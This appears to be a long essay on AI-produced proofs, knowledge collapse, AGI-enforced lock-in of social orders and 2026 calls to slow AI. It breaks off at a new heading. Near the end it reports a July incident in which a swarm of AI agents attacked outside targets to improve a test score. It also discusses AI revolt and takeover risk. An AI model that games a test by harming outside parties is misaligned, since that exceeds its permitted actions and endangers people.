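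The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. On 2 December Anthropic published an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no. An internal Claude model found the argument, which is only five pages long, as the headline of Antipov (2026) notes, *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"). According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the proof and improved its presentation. The auditors rebuilt the Lean version and ran it through three checkers. They also checked that it concerned Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader class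 of Banach spaces, which need not have angles.

### What people gain from the proofs

A welfarist starts with the effects on people's lives, which are small so far. Mathematicians had long suspected that the Riemann hypothesis was true and had proved many results that depend on it. Those results are now certain, but they were nearly certain before, so engineers could already rely on them with little risk. For example, a generalised form of the hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof also covers, guarantees that fewer than a million specified trials will show with certainty whether a 300-digit number is prime. Encryption software can already make do with about 40 random trials, which let a non-prime through less than once in 10²⁴ attempts, so the proof has not made anyone's messages noticeably safer.

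The methods may turn out to be more useful than the theorems. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, says some number theorists were already discussing what the new ideas could make possible. A hedonist would weigh such hopes against some distress among mathematicians now. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say many mathematicians are deeply unhappy about the recent AI results, and people hoping to enter the profession are particularly worried.

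An objective list theorist also counts understanding as a gain, and the Riemann proof has provided very little of it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The five-page proof solves a less famous problem, but by this measure it has probably done more good already, because a specialist can read it and see why the rule leaves nothing in place.

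Perfectionists have to decide whether AI-made proofs are achievements and, if so, whose. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement consists of a product and a difficult process that competently causes it. Difficulty is a matter of effort, and competence requires enough justified beliefs about how one's activity brings about the result. Someone who works hard for years and then makes a new drug by knocking over a flask has not achieved the discovery in Bradford's sense.

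Alpöge clearly passes the first test. Quanta Magazine observes that his result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. He does less well on the second, because he did not understand large parts of the argument when he released it. It seems fairest to credit him with the smaller achievement of competently steering Claude to a proof. The human contribution to the invariant subspace problem was smaller still. Anthropic's engineers worked hard to build Claude, but the counterexample is not their achievement, because they had no idea how their work would lead to it.

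So the Riemann proof ranks higher by human achievement, and the other proof ranks higher by human understanding. A perfectionist who doesn't care who achieves things could credit Claude with both, but on Bradford's account that requires Claude to make an effort, and nobody knows whether it does.

The proofs also affect what people can achieve later. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede 2026) asks whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many have said of chess and Go. People still play chess. On Bradford's account, this can be worthwhile because beating a strong opponent is difficult for a human, whatever a computer can do. A student who proves a known theorem unaided also achieves something, though not progress of the kind Knutzen values. On Masny's version of Knutzen's argument, the machine's discovery adds meaning to human history only if people engage with it, so working out why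 the Riemann hypothesis is true would still be a worthwhile human project.

### Thurston on proof and understanding

The mathematician William Thurston gave the standard defence of that project in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He argued that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proofs are one way to do it. His example was the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a long computer calculation, and many mathematicians disliked the result. Thurston thought that few of them really doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to know why it was true and couldn't learn this from the calculation.

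Thurston had also seen how rapid progress can drive researchers out of a field. Early in his career he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of good work remained. But his papers relied on background that few readers had, and they gave answers to people who wanted a way of thinking. When he later moved to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining the background and left many of the theorems to others, and the field grew.

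AI could do to many fields at once what Thurston did to foliations. OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, and Torres reports that most came from a single prompt. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that the company neglects the ordinary duties of anyone who proves a theorem, such as explaining which steps are new and giving credit for the rest. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to give a good "motivated explanation" the kind of credit they used to give a new proof. For centuries the profession could reward proofs as a proxy for understanding because people could hardly produce one without the other, but machines now can.

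De Toffoli and Duede go further and call the Riemann result an empty triumph. They think a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that a mathematician can check it alone instead of taking somebody's word for it. But anyone with a computer can check a proof of 17 million lines, and in some respects can check it better than a long paper. On the day Alpöge released his code, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt to prove the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after Vakil posted it, according to Torres, several people had written to him about problems that AI models had helped them find.

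So knowing that the hypothesis is true is worth something even to someone who doesn't know why. But the Lean code can't suggest the next question or show a student which of its ideas would work elsewhere. This may be temporary. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. The first, about the equations of an ideal fluid, has a readable proof. The second, about a more realistic fluid, has a paper with a clear strategy but still needs to be written up properly. Alpöge's proof comes last, and Tao expects it to take some time to digest. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres also cites, expects this to take years.

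In October an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since explained the proof. One of them called the implications "staggering". Few people can do this work. If AI systems produce ten times as many proofs while the number of people who can explain them stays the same, the total that people understand may still rise, but they will understand a much smaller share of what is known.

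### Can a language model create an explanation?

David Deutsch and his followers hold that explanations matter more than true statements. A good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one can't change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. Many of these thinkers have argued that language models can't create new explanations, because they only rearrange what people have already written. If so, AI could add results but never replace human inquiry as the source of new ideas.

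The proofs are strong evidence against the simplest version of this claim. No text in Claude's training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a suitable operator on a Hilbert space, since neither was known. Claude built on human mathematics, as every mathematician does. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers made this point about an earlier result by an OpenAI model, which Quanta Magazine cites. The model had used some difficult mathematics that people had produced, but Gowers thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

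A Deutschian could reply that a proof need not be an explanation, and the Riemann proof supports this. Landymore reports that Alpöge told his followers he bets "most is unnecessary in the end". An argument with so many removable parts is easy to vary. But the reply is much weaker for a five-page counterexample, which has little to remove, and for the quasi-Riemann proof, from which experts have drawn ideas they find illuminating. It would be strange to say that these ideas became explanatory only when a human read them.

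A better objection is that people chose the problems. Deutsch thinks a mind that creates knowledge also finds its own problems and has reasons for working on them. In a public conversation in Berlin in September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could truthfully explain how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

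By Deutsch's test, the autumn's results fall short, though perhaps not by much. Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and the invariant subspace problem was decades old, so the AI did not come up with either problem. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a different result about the zeta function, offered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude had recognized that a result it wasn't asked for was worth having, which is at least part of what Deutsch asks for. Anyone who still insists that no language model can create an explanation should say in advance what result would change their mind, as Deutsch did. Otherwise their claim can't be refuted, which is what Popper's followers object to in other people's theories.

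The epistemic-growth view leaves open who has to do the explaining. If AI systems can make conjectures and criticise each other's work, knowledge could keep growing while people understood less and less of it. A defender of the view might accept that in mathematics, where an independent program can catch nearly every false step. It would be riskier in economics or ethics. No program can check whether a theory of wellbeing is right, so people who had stopped following the arguments couldn't tell a discovery from a mistake.

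### AI use and the range of topics in science

Famous problems also show little about exploration, because people had already decided that they were worth solving. Researchers have to look at what large numbers of scientists study to find out whether AI leads them to try more new things or fewer.

The largest study is by Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They collected 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, going back to 1980, and trained a language model to pick out those that had used AI. To measure range, they placed each paper on a map on which papers with similar content lie close together, then compared how far samples of AI and non-AI papers spread out. Their main results were:

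| Measure | AI-assisted work compared with other work |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist | 4.84 times as many |
| Time to becoming a project leader | 1.37 years shorter |
| Range of topics | 4.63% narrower |
| Later researchers' engagement with one another | 22% lower |

The last row shows that papers building on the same earlier work were less likely to cite each other when that work used AI. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data. Each scientist benefits from working on these questions, but science as a whole studies a narrower range of topics.

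The 4.63 per cent is a difference between two groups of papers, not a rate of decline, so it can't be compounded over decades to predict how far the range will shrink. Because the study compares samples, it also leaves open whether scientists who publish three times as many papers cover more topics in total. Some of the gap in productivity must reflect the kind of scientist who takes up AI early. Most important, nearly all the papers predate systems that can prove theorems. For most of the period, "AI" meant tools that find patterns in large datasets, which suit fields that have a lot of data. A model that can reason from a few facts might suit neglected questions just as well.

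The results do show that individual success can rise while collective exploration falls. The incentive to pursue individual success is likely to outlast any particular tool, since young scientists will still want citations in 2035. People also leave a subject when they expect somebody else to get there first, as mathematicians did with foliations when Thurston was working on them, and they have little reason to start on a problem that a model may solve next week.

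### Feedback between people and models

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues (2025) study a different way AI could narrow inquiry. Language models learn from what people write, people adopt ideas from the models, and developers then train new models on what those people write. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this loop makes existing beliefs look better supported than they are.

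Suppose that 100 people each measure some quantity once, and a model pools the results into an estimate. Each person then combines this estimate with their own measurement, and believes that they have the equivalent of 101 measurements. If a new model treats their opinions as independent, it counts 100 × 101 = 10,100 measurements, though nobody has made a new one. A fresh measurement should get about one hundredth of the total weight, but the new model gives it only about one ten-thousandth. Any error that the first 100 people shared is then very hard to correct.

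Qiu and colleagues describe this process mathematically, showing that a group can become locked into a false belief when people and the language model trust each other enough. They also simulate it with language models and look for signs of it in about a million ChatGPT conversations. The variety of ideas in those conversations dropped suddenly after OpenAI released new versions of its models, and stayed lower.

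This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The conversations cover roughly a year and come from people who used a free service in return for sharing their chats. The mix of users may change when a new AI model arrives, or the same users may find new uses for it. A year of chats also can't show that beliefs will stay fixed for decades. The theoretical model's predictions extend that far, but only by assuming that people keep counting the same evidence twice. A steady supply of new observations that everyone recognised as new would weaken the loop. Lean has a similar effect in mathematics, because it rejects a false proof however many people and AI models endorse it.

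### Models of knowledge collapse

"Knowledge collapse" is the possibility that society comes to know less because AI makes answers so easy to get. Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025) models people who can learn either by traditional methods or from an AI that is cheaper but leaves out rare and eccentric ideas. What they learn then shapes public beliefs. With Peterson's default settings, if AI is 20 per cent cheaper than traditional methods, public beliefs end up 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount. People in the model can notice that unusual ideas are valuable and pay more to find them, which reduces the damage.

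*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, presents a newer model in which AI can erode general knowledge even if it is neither narrow nor wrong. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. A farmer, for instance, needs to know how crops grow and what her own soil is like. When she studies her soil, she also learns a little about soil in general, which other farmers can use. If an AI tells her what to plant, she doesn't need to study her soil, but other farmers lose what she would have found out. If the advice is accurate enough, and people respond by putting much less effort into learning, general knowledge eventually disappears.

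According to this result, more accurate AI advice can make people worse off in the long run, and their welfare is highest at some level of accuracy short of perfect. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help. Someone who cares only about welfare can therefore have a reason to fund human inquiry even when the AI's answers are better.

Both models describe where a society would settle if their assumptions continued to hold, and the proofs of 2026 cast doubt on those assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that general knowledge grows out of human effort, but Claude has just added to it. The Riemann proof also went beyond conventional approaches. Tao's first impression was that it used the full power of modern work in several deep areas of mathematics. If AI systems keep making and publishing discoveries, general knowledge need not vanish when people stop looking for it. Human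 understanding could still collapse, since a society could have a large store of correct answers that hardly anyone in it could explain.

In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Dustin Wright and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, phrasing the questions in 200 ways, and counted the different claims in the answers. Nearly every model gave a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. Larger models had a narrower range than smaller ones, but newer models tended to have a wider range than older ones, and letting a model look things up also widened it. This comparison of products on sale over a few years doesn't support the idea that the range must keep shrinking, and it suggests that developers can widen it if they choose to.

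The evidence for narrowing is decent over a few years and weak over decades. For centuries there are only models, which show how stasis could come about but not how likely it is.

### Which quantity should grow

AI may therefore increase the number of results, reduce the share that people understand and narrow the range of questions, all at the same time. A strategist who asks for "more knowledge" has not said whether that would be a success. Suppose that a foundation can pay for one of three programmes, with these invented results over ten years:

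| Programme | New theorems | Theorems people come to understand | New lines of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run AI on every listed open problem | 10,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Pay people to explain AI proofs | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Fund unusual questions, with or without AI | 500 | 100 | 100 |

Each programme is best on one measure. A hedonist would look for theorems with practical uses and might well choose the first, unless she feared that people would lose the ability to use or check them. An objective list theorist has good reason to choose the second, especially if the explanations reach students as well as specialists. A perfectionist who follows Bradford does too, because explaining a 60,000-page proof is difficult and requires understanding it. The epistemic-growth view favours the third, since a mistake that everyone shares is most likely to be found when somebody asks a question the others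 thought pointless.

The choice among theorems, understanding and variety also affects how well the growth of knowledge can serve as a working target for people who care about welfare. Theorems are the easiest to count, so a foundation that doesn't specify its target will probably end up funding them, even though they are also what AI now produces most easily. Understanding and variety are harder to measure. A foundation that wanted them would have to rely on cruder signs, such as whether people outside a project can explain its results, or how many of its questions nobody had thought to list.

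## A permanent social order kept in place by AI

A government that used AI to make its laws and values permanent would leave later generations no chance to change course, whereas a foundation that pays for the wrong kind of research can do so after ten years. Many rulers have wanted their arrangements to last forever, but they had to rely on soldiers who could mutiny and heirs who could want something else.

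Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any mental work that people can do, would free rulers from both problems. They say AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values or goals, and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone would or should try it.

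### How an institution's goals could outlast its founders

If a government that no rival could overthrow wanted to keep a constitution in force permanently, a written text would not be enough, because later judges could read the same words differently. William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, recounts the argument that the government would instead train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. The AGI could hold far more detail than a document, including how the founders would have wanted to settle thousands of awkward cases.

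The founders then have to protect the AGI from decay. A trained AI system is a long list of numbers, which computers can copy exactly, so the founders can keep copies in different places and use them to correct errors. Suppose that five sites each hold a copy, that each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in any year, and that machines compare the copies every year and restore the majority version. The original is lost only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 100 million. With nine sites, at least five copies must be corrupted in the same year, which would take about 8 trillion years on average.

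The AGI also needs power. It could run the country itself, or the government could build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. The robots would watch for anyone trying to build machines that obey anything else. A human dictator always needs people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse, whereas the robots would refuse only orders that broke the constitution.

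Many regimes have ended because a ruler died and the next one wanted something different. An AGI need not die, but it would have to keep learning as the world changed, and this might shift its goals. A government could therefore keep the original version and reload it periodically to check whether the goals of the version in charge have changed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

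### Designed citizens and lengthening terms of power

MacAskill's 2025 chapter extends the argument from institutions to people. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also choose the values of the people they governed. MacAskill thinks the citizens of a future dictatorship would more likely approve of it than secretly hate it, because their rulers would have designed them to approve, and such a regime would not need surveillance.

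A social order could also become permanent without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances as older generations die and newer ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who could choose their children's moral views might end that progress, even if they meant well.

The chapter also shows that lock-in doesn't require a single world power. Two countries could sign a treaty and build AGIs to enforce it, provided each could verify the loyalties of the other's military and police machines. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that every power could hold its territory indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this could happen among star systems, so that whoever claimed one first could keep it.

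Rulers could secure all of this in stages. A world government might be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". How long the government lasts depends on whether its risk of losing power falls from one term to the next. If the terms keep doubling in length and each carries a 10 per cent chance of losing power, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, or about 10,000 years, and a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty, or about 10 million years. It will almost certainly fall eventually. But if the chance of losing power halves with every term, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the government has an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

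MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement, but his reasoning challenges Tarsney's view that institutional reforms fade because later generations can undo them. An AGI that enforced the reforms would prevent later generations from undoing them.

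### Doubts about the technical case

In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy", and could cite only some informal notes by the physicist Riedel. Riedel's later paper with Finnveden and Shulman fills much of that gap, but some parts of the case are still much stronger than others.

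Storage is the strongest part of the argument, but the estimate of trillions of years assumes that the copies fail independently. A flaw in the software that compares them could corrupt all nine at once. It is much harder to be confident that the founders can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend. If they get it slightly wrong, the copying and enforcement will preserve the mistake.

Another weakness of reloading the original version is that someone would have to tell it what has changed. Madison had no opinion about whether a person with a thousand digital copies should get a thousand votes. If he could be brought back to rule on that, somebody would first have to explain two and a half centuries of history to him, and their explanation could influence his ruling. The reloaded AGI would have the same problem. If it learns enough to understand the new situation, its goals may drift too,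 and if it doesn't, it can't tell whether its successor has interpreted the constitution correctly. After a million years the order might still be in place, but with rules its founders would have hated.

Technology could also upset the order. MacAskill answers that a society at technological maturity has no more inventions to fear, and could predict and manage almost any natural disaster. But that protects only an order that completes its research before stopping it. An order that froze science in 2100 would remain exposed to whatever it did not yet understand. It could let its AGI continue research in secret, but then knowledge would grow without any person sharing in it.

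### Static societies and unforeseen problems

David Deutsch thinks that societies which suppress new ideas are fragile for this reason. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that prehistoric children needed creativity to learn skills such as making clothes and campfires, because they could learn them only by guessing what adults were trying to do. Yet technology hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years. He concludes that early cultures trained children to dread anything new, so that they used their creativity only to conform. He describes a static society as a "relentless struggle to prevent knowledge from growing" (quoted in P2P Foundation Wiki, *Dynamic vs Static Societies*).

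Such a society does well until it meets a problem that its traditions don't cover. *The Beginning of Infinity*, a Times Higher Education review of Deutsch's book, mentions Sparta and Easter Island among his examples, with Athens as the contrast. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast interview, he says that every creative society before the Enlightenment destroyed itself by impeding its own ability to solve problems. He thinks earlier human species died out for the same reason.

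The evidence for such a general claim is thin. Many archaeologists now doubt that Easter Island's population collapsed before Europeans arrived, and nobody knows how the Neanderthals treated inventors. Deutsch calls an open society "the only stable kind", but by his own account prehistoric societies stayed static for thousands of centuries, and the open societies he admires have existed for about three centuries. Individual tribes may often have died out while others continued the static way of life. A world government would have no other societies to continue its way of life, so one unsolved problem could end it.

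Deutsch also argues that static societies are cruel, because only people can suppress innovation in other people's minds, and they do it brutally. This argument applies less well to an order whose citizens are designed never to want to innovate, since they would never need punishing. Such an order might be as pleasant as its founders hoped and still be unable to cope with a new disease.

Nick Bostrom counts even a pleasant order of this kind as a disaster. In 2013 he defined an existential catastrophe as the extinction of Earth's intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He included permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Welfarists can accept this classification without valuing knowledge for its own sake, because a society that stops advancing in 2100 gives up all the benefits of later medicine and technology.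 But stagnation and extinction can both be catastrophes without being equally bad. On most welfarist views, a million years of contented lives is much better than extinction, so it matters how great a risk of extinction people would have to accept to avoid stagnation.

### A static order against an open one

Suppose that a static order gives its people 1 unit of welfare a century for 10,000 centuries, or 10,000 units in all. An open order with the same population gives them 10 units a century, but some of its discoveries are dangerous, and it runs a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each century. It therefore lasts 1 / 0.001 = 1,000 centuries on average, and its expected welfare is also 10,000 units. A different risk changes the ranking:

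| Open order's risk per century | Average duration in centuries | Expected welfare | Better on the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | static |
| 0.2% | 500 | 5,000 | static |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | equal |
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 20,000 | open |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100,000 | open |

A hedonist who accepted these figures and the total view should choose stasis whenever the open order's risk is above 0.1 per cent. At exactly 0.1 per cent, the two orders have the same expected welfare. But the open order produces more welfare than the static one only if it lasts more than 1,000 centuries, and the chance of that is 37 per cent. Its average depends on a minority of very long histories, so a cautious person might still prefer stasis.

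But these figures assume that the open order never improves, and the chance of improvement is most of the reason for keeping it open. If its welfare rose by 0.01 units each century, a thousandth of the starting level, the increases would add about 10,000 units in expectation over an average of 1,000 centuries. That would double the total, and the open order would remain the better choice until its risk reached about 0.16 per cent. But growth in knowledge could also raise the risk by making weapons easier to build.

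The figures also assume that nothing can go wrong with the static order. If Deutsch is right, the static order will sometimes meet a problem it can't solve. A 0.01 per cent chance of this in each century would reduce its expected welfare to about 6,300 units. At 0.1 per cent, the same risk as the open order, it would fall to about 1,000. Because the static order offers a tenth of the open order's welfare, it has to be much safer to be worth choosing.

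A moral mistake could do more damage than a plague. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the static order rests on a wrong its founders fail to notice, such as the suffering of animals or digital minds, and that this makes every century worth −20 units instead of 1. The order's expected welfare is then 0.9 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 200,000 = −11,000, so on these numbers it would be better if it had never existed. An open society might start with the same mistake, but if it noticed and stopped after five centuries, the expected loss would be only about 15 units.

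The choice also depends on who assigns the scores. A desire theorist might give the static order 10 units a century, since its designed citizens want nothing they lack, and would then prefer it unless the open order's risk was below 0.01 per cent. An objective list theorist could object that people who can't choose their own values are missing something good, however satisfied they are. A perfectionist who valued the open order's discoveries at an extra 5 units a century would tolerate a risk of up to 0.15 per cent. The view that the growth of knowledge has absolute priority is very hard to believe, because it implies choosing the open order even at a risk of 50 per cent a century, when it would last two centuries on average and yield 20 units instead of 10,000.

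Human extinction may not end all value, either. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived us, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually, and he puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our region at about one half. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps a quarter of what people usually think. Such civilisations might take hundreds of millions of years to appear, but someone who accepts the total view still has to count them, which favours the open order.

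People could try to lower the open order's risk. *Summary: High risk, low reward* describes a model in which eliminating one century's extinction risk is worth at most one century of welfare. In the example, removing a 0.1 per cent risk to 10,000 expected units for one century gains 10 units, the same amount the open order produces in a century. Halving the risk permanently gains another 10,000. The static order is therefore attractive because it lowers the risk permanently, and a reform that did the same without stopping research would be better than either order. Better defences against pandemics might be one such reform, though they would have to keep working as biology advanced.

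### Protecting criticism permanently

An open society can vote to close itself, so one could reasonably ask why defenders of openness don't lock in at least the freedom to criticise. Deutsch accepts part of this argument. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he credits the Enlightenment with discovering what Popper called "traditions of criticism". The phrase sounds contradictory, because a tradition keeps things the same and criticism is meant to change them, but this kind of tradition preserves the practice of letting people challenge everything else. Many people once thought this could never work because 51 per cent of voters would tax the other 49 per cent into starvation, but that did not happen.

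An AGI could turn the tradition into a permanent rule that nobody may punish criticism or stop voters from removing their rulers. This would be lock-in by Finnveden and colleagues' definition, but it need not lead to stasis. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have done something similar. Their liberal values have lasted about 250 years in modified form, and could last far longer if the United States leads in superintelligence and AGI-enforced institutions adopt those values.

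The enforcer would still have to interpret the rule, for example by deciding whether publishing the recipe for a deadly virus counts as free inquiry or as an attack on everyone else's ability to inquire. If the founders' AGI always makes the final decision, one theory of free speech is itself beyond criticism, but if citizens can overrule the AGI, a majority can abolish the protection. MacAskill also warns that a world that commits itself to a few minimal moral norms could slide into much more thorough lock-in.

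A compromise would be to make the protection hard but not impossible to repeal, for instance by requiring each generation to renew it. If renewal came up every fifty years and failed 2 per cent of the time, the protection would last 2,500 years on average. Defenders of the epistemic-growth view should probably accept that it would eventually lapse, because a rule that nobody can reconsider conflicts with their main reason for wanting openness. A welfarist who feared tyranny more than a badly drafted rule could reasonably prefer to make the protection permanent.

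### Deutsch on AI minds

An AGI guarding a permanent social order would have to keep one goal for millions of years and still outwit every threat to that order. Deutsch thinks no mind can do both. He imagines engineers in 1900 building a machine to find new ways of generating electricity. Nobody then would have listed the uranium atom as relevant, so a machine limited to ideas that seemed relevant would never have invented nuclear power. Because nobody knows in advance which ideas a problem will require, Deutsch says an AGI must have access to all of them, including ideas about what to aim for. A chess program gets better by searching more narrowly for a win, whereas an AGI could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or to invent a different game.

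Deutsch regards any creative mind as a person and thinks that forcing it to obey would be slavery. If he is right, the founders of a permanent order must choose between an obedient enforcer, which will eventually meet a problem it can't solve, and a creative one, which may come to reject the order's constitution.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, Deutsch's partner in the dialogue, agrees that a creative machine might need unlimited knowledge but asks why it would need unlimited goals. It could consider every idea in chemistry while pursuing only a cure. Deutsch answers that a creative mind has to choose between conflicting goals, such as pursuing steam power or solar power, and so needs values that it can change. Pinker's argument is stronger here, because an engineer can switch from steam to solar and still want cheap electricity. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that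 Alpöge produced with Claude also supports Pinker, since Claude did much of the later work toward a goal that a person had set. Deutsch could reply that language models are not AGIs. A goal that lasts through months of work on a proof also might not last through a million years of learning, so the founders' dilemma partly remains.

Deutsch also thinks freedom is the safest policy. He considers a slave revolt the most plausible way for AGI to cause a catastrophe. In an earlier essay quoted by Gizmodo, he warned that "creative beings cannot be enslaved forever". He would give AGIs full human rights and bring them up as members of an open society. According to the description of a February 2026 interview, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, he believes AGIs raised this way will pose no greater risk than humans do. If faster hardware lets them think faster, people can use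 it too.

The usual safety reply is that a new kind of mind may be a person and still not share our values. Deutsch estimates that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. That rate is low partly because of emotions that human children inherit, and an AGI might not have them. Even at the same rate, a trillion digital minds would include 10,000 dangerous ones. If those minds were copies of each other, one mistake in their upbringing could affect all of them. Deutsch doubts that AGIs would copy themselves much, since each would own the computer it ran on and would have to get another for its copy. But a government or company that wanted an army of them would have no such reason to hold back. Pinker would avoid the problem by building AI as tools instead of agents.

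The legal scholar Peter Salib defends AI rights without relying on Deutsch's theory of creativity. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), he argues that how very capable AIs treat us will depend partly on how we treat them, and that keeping them as property probably makes a catastrophe more likely. So concern for human safety can support rights as well as restrictions. When nobody can yet tell whether an AGI is safe, there is a case for restricting it first, because people can lift restrictions later but may be unable to take power back from a hostile mind. But the restrictions would have to be temporary in practice. MacAskill's escape velocity applies to the people who control AI as much as to any other rulers, and they could keep finding reasons to extend their control for another ten years.

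A designer could try to prevent a revolt by making AIs that want to serve. Bales's *Against Willing Servitude* calls an AI's servitude willing if it desires to serve and has no contrary desires. Deutsch's warning about slave revolts would not apply to such an AI, and a desire theorist may struggle to say what is wrong with its life. Citizens designed to approve of a permanent government are in much the same position. Anyone who thinks this design wrongs them, however happy they are, has reason to object to designing willing AI servants too.

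## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

In 2026, many of the people who build the most capable AI systems asked the US government to help them prepare to slow down. Their request made it a practical question whether people can keep a temporary restriction on AI from becoming permanent.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

About 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories thought that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems could then improve faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the government to support international work on "the technical and governance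 tools needed to deliberately pace" that research. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary. An employee could therefore sign without thinking that development was already too fast.

By September, Amodei supported slowing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside targets to get a better score on a test. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

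In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026) summarises its five principles in *AI*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Models could pass certain thresholds of ability only if safety had improved to match.

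The wait is the most novel part. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has begun with 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's rule covers only research meant to make future AI more capable, so staff can still use a new model during those two weeks to test security, prove theorems or look for drugs. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model from November to at least January, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better defences against misuse.

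Amodei mostly appeals to welfare. He started out as a biologist, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to bring great benefits in "medicine, science, poverty reduction, and the quality of human life". He also hopes for a renaissance of democracy and wants the public to have time to deliberate. The letter's signatories want a "dramatically better future" but don't specify what would make it better. Amodei and the signatories treat understanding mainly as a way to keep AI safe and useful, and neither he nor they rank the growth of knowledge above welfare. Comparing a slowdown's effects on welfare, excellence and knowledge therefore goes beyond their arguments.

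### Objections from both sides

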